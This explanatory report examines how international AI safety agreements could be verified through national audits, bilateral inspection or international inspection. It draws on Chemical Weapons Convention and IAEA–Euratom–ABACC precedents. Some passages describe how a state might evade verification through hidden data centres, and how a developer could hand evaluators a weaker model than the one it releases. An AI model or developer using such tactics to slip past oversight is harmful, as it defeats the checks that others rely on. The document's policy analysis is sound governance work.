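# Verification arrangements for AI safety: national audits versus international inspection

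## What does it mean for a national audit to replace an international inspection?

States that sign an agreement usually want to verify that the other parties keep it, but treaties differ considerably in who does the verification. The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) show that some security agreements set up an international body to check compliance, while others relied on states to comply voluntarily. In a middle arrangement, a national authority or a partner state examines the sites and an international body checks the examiners. Governments that want common safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) would have to choose among the same options.

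Suppose two states worry that a future AI model could help somebody build a biological weapon. They agree that any developer on their territory must declare a training run above a set size before starting it, and must test the resulting model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it widely. They measure size in compute, here the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips perform during training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls such a limit a compute threshold, above which a violation becomes possible and every training run must be checked. The two states might set theirs at 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the figure that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave for the most powerful systems of that year. They could use the declaration procedure described in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier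 AI*, in which the developer notifies its host government or a designated international body, and the compute supplier confirms the notification before granting access to large numbers of chips.

The problem is how each government can know that the other's developers comply. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President Vance declining to say whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. No agreement like the one in this example exists. The United States and China did agree in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither comes with any means of verification.

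Proposals for closing this gap do not all use key terms in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation by a qualified person, which gives others assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Assurance here means the degree of confidence that the examination justifies. In a national audit, the developer's own government examines the developer, or an auditor does so with that government's authorisation or on its orders.

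An inspection is a direct examination of sites, records or systems. Wasil and colleagues expect an inspection of an AI developer to consist of interviews, checks of documents and training transcripts, and perhaps a code review. An auditor would do much the same things, so the difference is mainly in who sends the examiners and whom they report to. In an international inspection, they work for an international body.

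Brundage and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean keeping a continuous watch on a developer's systems, which matters because a change to a model can make last month's audit conclusion misleading. An international monitor instead watches the national or bilateral inspectors and checks their work, and does not routinely inspect developers itself.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses "verification" broadly, for any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Brundage and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute. A national auditor can confirm every figure a developer hands over, and the partner state may still have only a foreign auditor's word to rely on. The two states in the example want verification in the broad sense.

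A national audit can replace an international inspection in two ways. National auditors might replace only the inspectors' visit, collecting the evidence and passing it to the international body, which would check it and reach an independent conclusion. Or they might also replace the conclusion, so that the international body adopts their verdict. Which of these is possible depends largely on what the auditors send, because an international body that receives only a one-page certificate can do little except adopt the verdict.

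### Four arrangements

The two states could organise the checking in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who gains access to the developer | Who reaches the conclusion | Who can dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection | Staff of an international body | The international body | The inspected state; the partner state, if it holds contrary evidence |
| National audit with an international monitor | National auditors; the monitor only as far as the agreement allows | National auditors on the developer, the monitor on the audit | The monitor; the partner state through the monitor |
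| Bilateral inspection with reports to an international monitor | Inspectors from the partner state | The inspecting state on the developer, the monitor on the reports | The inspected state; the monitor; other member states through the monitor |
| National audit alone | National auditors | National auditors or their government | Nobody outside the country who has seen the evidence |

Harack and colleagues call verification direct when a state or a central international institution examines another state's behaviour, and indirect when it relies on another institution, typically a domestic regulator, to do so. International inspection is direct. The partner state still has to trust the international body, since its own officials may see only the final report, but that body does not belong to the country under examination.

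When an international monitor checks a national audit, verification is indirect, and the value of the monitor's opinion depends on its access. A monitor that reads only summaries can tell whether the auditors followed a procedure. If it can also read their working files or repeat some of their tests (called re-performance), it has a basis for challenging their conclusions. Under a variant called jurisdictional certification, an international organisation instead assesses whether, and how completely, a state has written the agreed standards into its domestic law, much as international bodies do in civil aviation, shipping and finance.

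Bilateral inspection is harder to place on that scale because it is direct for the two states, whose own people walk through the other side's data centres, but indirect for any third country that relies on their reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause for this situation, which limits international inspectors to verifying what the bilateral inspectors have not adequately covered. For AI, Brundage and colleagues assume that competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access and would rather use independent auditors as intermediaries. They call this assumption conservative and note that rival states have inspected each other's missile facilities.

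If nobody checks the national auditors' reports, the partner state must rely on satellites, customs records, estimates of power consumption and whatever its intelligence services learn. These sources can reveal a large data centre, but they provide much less information about which model the chips inside it trained, or whether anybody tested that model. The partner may well have suspicions, but it has no evidence to contest a particular audit.

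### Three questions inside one assurance

When a government announces that its developers comply with the agreement, it makes three claims. Each requires different evidence, and any one can be false while the others are true.

One claim is that the developer followed the rule. Even this has to be made specific before anybody can check it, because "tested for dangerous capabilities" doesn't name the model, the tests or the result that counts as acceptable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) describes this step as turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models: the evaluators must be sure they have the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the tests must measure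 the property in question. The first matters because a developer could pass even an excellent test by handing over a weaker model than the one it later releases.

Another claim is that the auditor did the work properly, which is separate from whether the developer complied. An auditor might sign a certificate without opening the training logs, and the certificate could still be true because the developer happened to comply. A developer might also deceive a conscientious auditor. Evidence of a careless audit therefore does not show that the developer broke the rule, but it does remove the reason for believing that the developer kept it. The issue hardly arises in purely technical work on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for instance, studies the methods of checking and leaves open which organisation should apply them. Somebody has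 to examine the auditor's work once a partner state relies on a national auditor to check the developer.

The remaining claim is that the state declared everything it had to. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate verification goal with two parts. Verifiers must account for all use of the AI data centres they know about, and they must establish that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for a violation. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar "completeness problem" for companies, which is confirming that a developer has disclosed every relevant system and training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also lists ways to find covert projects separately from ways to monitor declared organisations and chips.

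A national audit can contribute to the first of those two parts. An auditor with access to a company's records can compare the hours its chips ran with the work it declared, and ask about any difference. But even a thorough audit of a developer examines only an organisation that somebody has already identified, so the auditor has no particular reason to know about a government laboratory elsewhere in the country.

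A state that wants to cheat can choose where to do it. Baker and colleagues point out that it would choose the part of the verification system where detection is least likely, so the whole system's chance of detecting a breach equals the chance at its weakest point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors would catch 90 per cent of breaches in declared training runs, while outsiders would have a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A cheating government would use the hidden data centre, and the partner state would have a 20 per cent chance of finding out. Improving the audits to catch 99 per cent of breaches in declared runs would not change that. Baker and colleagues add that their rule of thumb ignores small violations spread over several places. Even so, it suggests that the partner state should ask what a national audit is supposed to replace before it asks how good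 the audit is.

### Why states might accept the substitution, and why they might not

The main attraction of a national audit is probably that it would at least keep a company's secrets inside the country. An inspector who wants to know what a company trained may need to come close to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its algorithms and its data, all of which would be very valuable to rivals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location and capacity of data centres can reveal strategically valuable information. Companies have resisted international verification for similar reasons before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

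Harack and colleagues expect that states under examination will tend to favour indirect verification, which lets them keep their most valuable secrets behind information barriers, while states doing the examining will want direct verification because it yields more reliable information. In the two-state example, each government is in both positions, so each would presumably like to audit its own developers and inspect the other's. A government's enthusiasm for national audits is therefore weak evidence that they are good enough.

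Sovereignty is another reason a state might prefer national audits. On-site inspections by foreigners can look like interference in domestic affairs even when they would reveal no secrets. Wasil and colleagues think a state's willingness to accept such inspections will vary with international tension and with how seriously it takes the risks.

The scarcity of experts is a less straightforward argument for relying on national audits than it first looks. Few people can examine an advanced AI model, and an international inspectorate would have to recruit them from the same pool as everybody else. But national bodies have limited capacity too. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, and they find no single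 specialised body in China, where several agencies share oversight. Relying on national auditors would reduce an international body's need for experts only if those auditors had enough of their own.

UNIDIR's handbook *Coming to Terms with Security* calls verification a bargain compared with the price of weapons and armed forces. If that holds for AI, expense is a reason to avoid waste but a weak reason to go without international inspectors. A better argument for relying on national audits is that they avoid duplication. Where national auditors have already interviewed the engineers and read the logs, a second team repeating this work takes up the developer's time and may learn nothing new. International oversight will depend on national oversight in any case. Paul Triolo, a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even to exchange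 warnings about incidents, the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report them.

The main objection to replacing international inspection with a national audit is that a national auditor may answer to the party under suspicion, whereas an international team works for somebody else. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues describe in most detail, such as disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, chiefly protect auditors against pressure from the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free of political influence, which is harder to arrange when the government has something to hide. Scher and Thiergart treat that as the main case to plan for, assuming that governments will play a large part in AI development and that serious attempts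 at evasion will come from well-resourced states. An auditor in such a state could have no ties to the developer and still depend on the government for its licence, its access and its staff's security clearances.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that developers' self-reports do not remove the need for external oversight. To the partner state, a national audit that nobody checks has much the same weakness, because the government that vouches for the auditor is also a party to the agreement. An international monitor would help to the extent that it can see the auditor's evidence and say publicly when the auditor was wrong.

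## When may bilateral inspection replace international inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) bans chemical weapons and requires every member state to destroy any it has. Its members set up an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check that they do so. Article IV gives OPCW inspectors access to every place where a member stores or destroys chemical weapons, and lets them monitor those places with on-site instruments. Paragraphs 13 to 16 of the article make an exception for members that already inspect each other.

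The inspectors work for the OPCW's Technical Secretariat. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states serving two-year terms, decides whether to apply the exception.

### Three tests and 28 votes

Paragraph 13 applies when two or more members have their own agreement on verifying the storage and destruction of chemical weapons. The Council "shall decide" to limit the OPCW's verification to measures that complement those taken under the agreement, if it considers that the agreement meets three conditions.

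The bilateral agreement's verification rules must be consistent with the Convention's. Lawyers can settle this before any inspection by comparing the two texts. The comparison should have been easy for the agreement the drafters had in mind, a 1990 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Convention's detailed rules for verifying destruction came from a draft protocol to that treaty, according to the US government's official commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

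The agreement, as implemented, must also provide "sufficient assurance of compliance" with the Convention. Compliance with the agreement alone would not be enough. The 1990 treaty let each side keep 5,000 tons of chemical agent, whereas the Convention allows no stockpile, so inspectors could have confirmed that a state was honouring the treaty while it was breaking the Convention. The Convention does not define sufficient assurance, so the Council decides how much is enough. It is also unclear whether bilateral inspections must have begun before the Council decides. The US government's commentary describes the Council as assessing a "proposed" regime, in which case it would have to judge the inspections by how they are expected to work.

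The last condition is that the parties keep the OPCW "fully informed about their verification activities". This presumably means sharing something closer to the inspectors' own reports, since the Council could judge little from conclusions alone.

If the Council finds that an agreement passes all three tests, it must cut back the OPCW's inspections. The US government also reads the clause this way, and says the obligation is meant to encourage members to accept legitimate bilateral arrangements. The obligation is weaker in practice, because the Council itself judges whether an agreement passes. A member that dislikes the arrangement can vote that the assurance is insufficient, and paragraphs 13 to 16 provide no appeal.

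A reduction in inspections is surely a matter of substance, which requires the support of two thirds of all Council members, not just those voting. The proposal therefore needs 28 of 41 votes. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and any 14 members can block the proposal by withholding their support. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* web page, consensus has generally guided the Council in practice, so the sponsors of a bilateral arrangement would probably want many more than 28 votes.

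The same voting rule could later make it hard to restore full inspection. Paragraphs 13 to 16 do not explain how the Council would do this if a bilateral arrangement went wrong, although the US government assumes that it could. If restoring inspection is also a matter of substance, 28 members would have to agree to it, and 14 could block it. An expiry date would avoid this problem, because full inspection would then resume unless the Council voted to renew the reduction.

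The exception also covers only agreements between member states, so a government cannot use it by auditing its own weapons depots. Article V repeats the clause in paragraphs 16 to 19 for factories that produced chemical weapons. But Article VI, which opens the ordinary chemical industry to inspection, has no provision for bilateral inspection to replace the OPCW's. Article VI is the closer precedent for commercial AI developers, which resemble chemical companies more than army depots.

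### What survives the decision, and who pays

After a decision in favour, the two states' inspectors would do most of the inspecting, and the OPCW would have the right to monitor how they carried out their agreement. The US government takes the narrow view that the Technical Secretariat may make sure the bilateral inspections follow the Convention's verification rules, but may not become directly involved, for example by supervising the inspectors. This is only one government's reading, and the US expected to be inspected itself. The Convention refers simply to a right to monitor implementation.

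On the narrow reading, the OPCW would depend heavily on what the two states chose to report. Even rivals, who seem unlikely to cover up for each other, have little reason to report each other's delays promptly when both are behind schedule. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle, 2007) recounts that both the United States and Russia needed to extend their deadline for destroying their most dangerous weapons from April 2007 to April 2012.

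Under paragraph 15, a state must still declare to the OPCW where its chemical weapons are and provide a detailed inventory, even if OPCW inspectors will rarely visit. Without these declarations, the OPCW could not tell which sites the bilateral inspectors had missed, and so could not decide what its complementary checks should cover.

Members also appear to keep the right to request challenge inspections, although paragraphs 13 to 16 do not mention them. Paragraph 13 limits verification under Article IV, whereas Article IX gives each member the right to request a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. A third country that distrusted the bilateral reports could therefore use Article IX to bring in international inspectors, though it might be reluctant to do so. According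 to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), no member had started a challenge inspection in the Convention's first five and a half years.

The cost rules favour states with weapons when the Council limits the OPCW to complementary measures. A state that possesses chemical weapons pays for the verification of their storage and destruction unless the Council decides otherwise. Under the limited role, all members share the cost of the complementary measures and the monitoring, in proportions based on the United Nations scale of contributions. If the Council later restores full inspection, the inspected state pays again. The US government describes these rules as an incentive for possessors to choose cheaper bilateral arrangements.

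The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) gives the contributions that US officials expected: 24.96 per cent for the United States and 5.67 per cent for Russia. As a hypothetical example, suppose full OPCW inspection of both countries' weapons sites cost $10 million a year, and complementary checks and monitoring cost $2 million. Without a Council decision, the two countries would pay the whole $10 million. With a decision, the United States would pay about $500,000 towards the OPCW's work, Russia about $113,000 and the other members nearly $1.4 million.

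The two countries would also have to pay for inspecting each other, which is expensive. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that US agencies planned to spend $717 million over six years on chemical weapons treaties (GAO, 1994). That sum included the cost of hosting Russian inspectors and sending American ones to Russia, as well as research and aid to Russia.

For the other members, the arrangement is less attractive than "avoiding duplication" makes it sound. In principle, they pay nothing for ordinary inspections of another state's weapons. After a decision under paragraph 13, they would pay most of the OPCW's remaining costs and receive less direct evidence. They also hold nearly all the seats on the Council, which makes that decision.

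### The agreement that never entered into force

The one obvious use of the exception was an agreement between Russia and the United States, which would have covered roughly 98 per cent of the chemical agent that the OPCW had to monitor. Kelle reports that four countries initially declared chemical weapons, totalling nearly 70,000 metric tons of agent at 33 locations. Russia had about 40,000 tons of this and the United States 28,575.

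The United States proposed the clause. According to the Senate committee, it did so because it wanted a direct part in monitoring the destruction of Russia's weapons, it already had the 1990 treaty, and both governments wanted to keep costs down.

The two presidents signed that treaty, known as the Bilateral Destruction Agreement, on 1 June 1990. Its official text, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990), required both sides to stop producing chemical weapons and to begin destroying them by the end of 1992. Each had to destroy half its stock by the end of 1999 and reduce it to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. Once a global convention had been in force for eight years, the limit would fall to 500 tons.

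The agreement let each side station inspectors permanently at the other's destruction plants and monitor the plants continuously with instruments. Each side could also inspect the other's former production plants to confirm that they were idle, and visit its storage sites once a year. But the agreement left the detailed procedures to a separate document, which the two governments undertook to finish by 31 December 1990.

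Even as written, the 1990 text would have had difficulty meeting the three tests. The yearly visits to storage sites were to end when the global convention entered into force, which is when the Council could first have relied on them. Each side also had to send its conclusions only to the other, and under a related 1989 memorandum neither could disclose the other's stockpile data without explicit consent. The parties could hardly have kept the OPCW fully informed on those terms. They could have fixed both problems in the later negotiations, but those never produced a final agreement.

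According to the Senate committee, the talks came closest to success in March 1993, when the delegations agreed on detailed procedures and updated provisions, subject to their governments' approval. Russia then withheld its approval, citing the rules for converting former weapons plants to civilian use and the cost of destroying its stockpile. GAO also cites disputes over how many inspections to hold and how to conduct them, and regards Russia's shortage of money and technology as the underlying problem. Russia said it needed $1 billion in foreign aid. By early 1994, the United States had pledged $55 million and Germany $2.9 million.

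Khripunov and Parshall's *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1999) confirms that the agreement never came into force, despite intensive negotiations. It describes mutual suspicion and, at times, Soviet and Russian reluctance to be open. But it also found that the two countries' scientists cooperated well on methods of destroying the weapons, so the difficulty seems to have been mainly political and administrative. In January 2003 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency still listed the verification protocol as uncompleted. The dates below, from the agreement, GAO, Kelle and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, show how far events fell behind the plan.

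| Deadline in the 1990 agreement | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1990 | Finish the inspection procedures | Still unfinished in January 2003 |
| 31 December 1992 | Both sides begin destruction | The United States began in July 1990; Russia had not begun by March 1994 |
| 31 December 1999 | Each side has destroyed half its stock | In April 2000 Russia missed the Convention's separate target of 1 per cent of its most dangerous weapons |
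| 31 December 2002 | Neither side has more than 5,000 tons | By late 2006 the United States had destroyed just over 40 per cent of its most dangerous weapons, and Russia about 16 per cent |

*The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn and Scott, 1995) argues that a respected international organisation should do the verifying, because unilateral verification by adversaries is always much weaker and tends to cause disputes. The 1990 agreement supports the point about disputes, which arose before inspections could begin. Because the inspections never took place, the agreement doesn't show whether verification by adversaries is weaker.

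### The Senate committee's fallback

By 1996 the Senate committee saw a real risk that the bilateral agreement would never take effect. It recommended that the Senate approve the Convention with seven conditions, the third of which addressed this risk. Before the United States could complete its ratification, the President would have to certify that the United States and Russia had concluded, or would shortly conclude, an agreement on carrying out the bilateral inspections, and that its procedures would "meet or exceed" the Convention's. Alternatively, he could certify that the OPCW's Technical Secretariat would be ready, when the Convention entered into force, to submit a plan for full monitoring that included American and Russian sites.

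The bilateral option was arguably stricter than paragraph 13, which requires only that the two sets of rules be consistent. The international option was weaker than it looks because it required only readiness to submit a plan, which would not itself provide inspectors. The committee explained that the OPCW's budget planners had assumed that the United States and Russia would do most of the monitoring of each other's sites. Without the bilateral agreement, the Technical Secretariat might therefore not have enough inspectors.

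The committee also worried about what the United States would lose. It expected fewer inspections of Russian sites than originally planned, with OPCW staff conducting them instead of Americans. The United States would have no guaranteed access to the detailed results because, as Dorn and Scott explain, the OPCW's Director-General keeps the report of a routine inspection in strict confidence and informs the Council only if doubts about compliance remain. A government can therefore learn less about what its rival has from international inspection than from bilateral inspection, even when international inspection is more impartial.

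A committee proposed Condition 3 in 1996, so it does not show what the full Senate demanded when it consented on 24 April 1997. The missing protocol did not keep either country out of the Convention. Blackwood (1999), in *Arsenic and Old Weapons*, notes that both ratified it in 1997.

### The OPCW inspects anyway

The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and OPCW inspectors were at an American destruction plant in Tooele, Utah, by 1 June. The OPCW also monitored the Tooele plant continuously. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency counted 340 OPCW visits and inspections at US military sites by January 2003, compared with more than 1,050 initial and routine inspections worldwide. The two counts may not use the same categories, but they suggest that US military sites accounted for roughly a third of the OPCW's inspections.

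These figures are probably the best available guide, though a rough one, to how much more inspector time the OPCW needed without the agreement. Some of the 340 visits would have taken place anyway as complementary checks, and the figure excludes Russia.

The Council almost certainly never took a decision under paragraph 13 on the US–Russian agreement. The agreement was not in force, so the Council had no implementation to assess, and the OPCW was inspecting American sites itself. Writing about the finances, Kelle also describes the possessor states as reimbursing the OPCW under the ordinary rule and mentions no reduction in its inspections.

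In principle, the failure should have cost the OPCW little, since the inspected states had to reimburse it. In practice, Kelle writes, the United States and Russia tried to keep their reimbursements as small as possible, and the dispute came down to how to define an inspector's salary. The eventual compromise set the daily rate at the annual salary divided by 365, even though inspectors work fewer days than that. With a hypothetical salary of $73,000 and 220 working days a year, the inspected state would pay $200 for a day that cost the OPCW about $332, and the other members would have to cover the difference through the regular budget.

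Kelle considers the inspection fees almost negligible compared with the cost of destroying the weapons. That may help to explain why the financial incentive in paragraph 16 failed to save the bilateral agreement. Russia would have paid less in inspection fees, but it was seeking $1 billion to destroy its stockpile.

For the OPCW, however, even modest sums could matter. In remarks published by Scoop, the US ambassador Javits warned that income from inspections at destruction plants might never arrive if the plants ran late. He recalled that in 2001 the organisation had been forced to "savagely cut" other work, including inspections of the chemical industry. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Fails to Agree on Budget, Russian Request for Extension* reports that the organisation's head, Pfirter, expected the number of working destruction plants to rise from six to 12 between 2003 and 2005,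 while proposing a budget that left several posts vacant. The missing bilateral agreement was only one cause of this strain, but under a working agreement American and Russian inspectors would have done much of the inspection work.

Full international inspection is the Convention's default, and the exception for bilateral inspection begins only when the Council votes for it. Because of this, when the bilateral agreement failed to take effect, OPCW inspectors already had the right to enter, and nobody had to amend the treaty or negotiate new access. If the treaty had started from bilateral inspection and left international inspection to be arranged later as a fallback, most of the world's declared chemical weapons would have had no routine inspection.

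The three tests are clear enough for a council to apply, although the OPCW's Executive Council apparently never had occasion to apply them to the agreement they were meant for. The weak point was planning, because the OPCW budgeted as if the signed agreement were already providing inspections. An international body in the same position would do better to recruit for the full workload until the substitute is operating, and afterwards to keep enough inspectors to take over again if it breaks down. That reserve costs money, so relying on other inspectors would save less than its supporters expect, and the savings would come later.

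## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency use the work of regional inspectors?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Unlike the OPCW, which budgeted for bilateral inspectors who never started work, the IAEA has worked alongside two other inspectorates for decades. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which oversees civil nuclear material across the European Union, has inspected jointly with the IAEA since 1977. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) works with the IAEA under an agreement that took effect in 1994.

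Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 50 and ships 40 should have 110 left. Inspectors count and measure the material, send samples to a laboratory and compare the results with the plant's books. If they find only 109 kilograms, the missing kilogram is "material unaccounted for", which could be due to a measurement error or a diversion. Between visits, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and cameras record what has moved. The IAEA counts this work in person-days (one inspector at a site for one day).

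### Two inspectorates at the same plants

Six countries founded Euratom in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT, and made it responsible for ensuring that nobody diverted civil nuclear material. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), five of the six signed the NPT in 1968 but would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. That agreement followed in 1973.

Article 3 of the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973) requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations, while taking "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is. Article 4 requires all parties to avoid unnecessary duplication. These duties conflict, because repeating a Euratom inspector's measurement gives the IAEA better evidence but takes more work than relying on it. Neither article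 specifies how much repetition is necessary.

In practice, IAEA and Euratom inspectors duplicated much of each other's work. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA safeguards officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes the arrangements used until 1992. Under the "observation regime", Euratom's inspectors did the work while the IAEA's inspectors watched. Under the "joint team" arrangement, both did it together. One uranium fuel plant took 450 person-days of IAEA effort a year under observation. Two plants making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, took about 650 and 410 under joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call these plants extreme cases, but fuel plants accounted for 60 per cent of all inspection effort under the agreement.

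The IAEA and Euratom also duplicated laboratory work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom's territory. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many and estimate that half the combined total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

Observing inspections instead of conducting them saves little staff time if the observer has to stay with the inspector all day. Similarly, an international monitor of AI audits would need almost as many experts as an international inspectorate if its staff sat through every audit.

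### What the New Partnership Approach saved

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and Euratom's commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed an agreement called the New Partnership Approach, which ended both earlier arrangements. The two organisations would plan inspections together, use the same instruments and procedures, share laboratories and cooperate on training and research. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report the IAEA's inspection effort before and after the change.

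| Where | Earlier arrangement | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | Joint team | About 650 | About 330 | 49% |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | Joint team | About 410 | 290 (in 1993) | 29% |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | Observation | 450 | 65 | 86% |
| All sites under the agreement | Both | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | 60% |

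The totals overstate what cooperation achieved. Two large facilities had shut down in the meantime, and the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. The IAEA had also been doing more than its safeguards criteria required. At uranium fuel plants, it cut its visits to roughly the required number and sent one inspector to each interim visit. It could presumably have made some of those cuts without Euratom's help.

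The IAEA planned to replace some of the remaining inspectors with equipment. At the second mixed-oxide plant, inspectors would visit for four or five days a month instead of being there continuously, once automatic instruments could track the material between visits. The IAEA expected this to reduce the inspection effort there to 150 person-days a year. It moved the resources it saved to other work, including safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

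### One job, one person

The central working rule of the new approach was "one job, one person". One inspector would carry out a task, whichever organisation employed them, and both organisations would use the result. The scheme covered 40 ordinary power reactors. Each would have one full inventory check a year and three shorter inspections at quarterly intervals. A single inspector from either organisation could carry out a quarterly inspection, so the IAEA might have nobody at the reactor on some visits.

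The IAEA therefore needed ways to tell whether a Euratom inspector had made a mistake or misled it. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call these quality control measures. They give no general list, but the reactor plan includes examples. Euratom's inspectors could install and remove sealed camera units on their own. The units were designed to reveal tampering and carried devices that showed where they had been installed. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. An inspector who opened a unit or put it in the wrong place should have left evidence that the IAEA could find. One of the camera systems still lacked its tamper-indicating device when Thorstensen and Chitumbo described the plan in 1995.

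Blix had to persuade the IAEA's other member states that the partnership with Euratom was not a special deal for Europe. In June 1992 he told the Board of Governors, the body of member states that supervises the IAEA, that these states would accept a real partnership but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". He said the IAEA needed to keep its access to all necessary information, its ability to draw independent conclusions, and enough assurance to meet its own safeguards goals. On this view, the IAEA could use Euratom inspectors' counts as long as it could check them.

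Thorstensen and Chitumbo go further and write that the IAEA itself performs all the activities its criteria require. That is hard to reconcile with an inspection that no IAEA inspector attends. More accurately, the IAEA delegated some of the labour and made the judgements itself. Thorstensen and Chitumbo also measure only the inspectors' effort, not whether the reduced system was as likely to detect a diversion. Both worked in the IAEA department that ran the scheme, so their view that it remained effective is not an outside assessment.

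The IAEA could rely on Euratom in particular because Euratom had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories, and staff who could calibrate instruments, verify seals and follow up discrepancies. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the approach could spread only to places where partners had the necessary technical capabilities. A new inspectorate would therefore have to show that it could do the work before the IAEA reduced its own work.

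### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

ABACC grew out of a gradual exchange of visits between Argentina and Brazil, neighbours with advanced nuclear programmes. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines visited Brazil's plant at Aramar in 1988. Enrichment plants are sensitive because they can produce uranium for reactors or for bombs. The two governments created ABACC in July 1991 to verify that all their nuclear activities were peaceful.

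ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Its permanent secretariat has only six members from each country, and most of its inspectors have other jobs. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), they work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Each government nominates inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them.

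ABACC considers the inspectors' industrial experience an advantage, and it probably is, because people who work with nuclear fuel should have a good idea of where it could go missing. But it also creates a conflict of interest. An inspector may return to a plant that colleagues from the other country will soon inspect, which gives both sides a reason to be lenient. In their request for observer status for ABACC (United Nations, *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials*, 2025), the two governments argue that cross-inspection helps to ensure impartial results. That is convincing if the worry is that one country will deceive the other, but less so if both might protect a shared interest against everybody else.

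The four-party agreement, which Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991, addresses that second worry by bringing in the IAEA. According to NTI's summary, the IAEA verifies ABACC's results through independent measurements and observations, and takes account of how effective ABACC's system is. The two agencies coordinate to avoid duplication, but each draws its own conclusion, so the IAEA would need its own grounds for agreeing with ABACC that nothing was wrong at a plant.

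The nuclear agreements leave the IAEA responsible for reaching a view on all the declared material, but it can use ABACC's work to do so at lower cost. The chemical weapons clause, by contrast, would have left the OPCW only complementary checks.

The IAEA and ABACC do much of the daily work together. They use the same surveillance and measuring equipment, and ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil in 2024. They audit plants' accounts with common software that ABACC developed. They also train together, and ABACC describes a course on Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA.

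In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections, with 98 inspectors on its list and 75 facilities under safeguards. In 2024 it carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check the design of facilities. That year ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments.

Inspections in Brazil took up 387 of the 543 inspector-days in 2024, although Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina. One reason was the transfer of spent fuel from the Angra 2 reactor to dry storage, which required inspectors almost continuously from April to September. If ABACC kept strictly to cross-inspection, the 28 Argentine inspectors it called up averaged about 14 days each on inspections, and the 27 Brazilians about six. Reciprocal inspection can place quite different burdens on two partners with the same rights.

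### Can ABACC take the place of the Additional Protocol?

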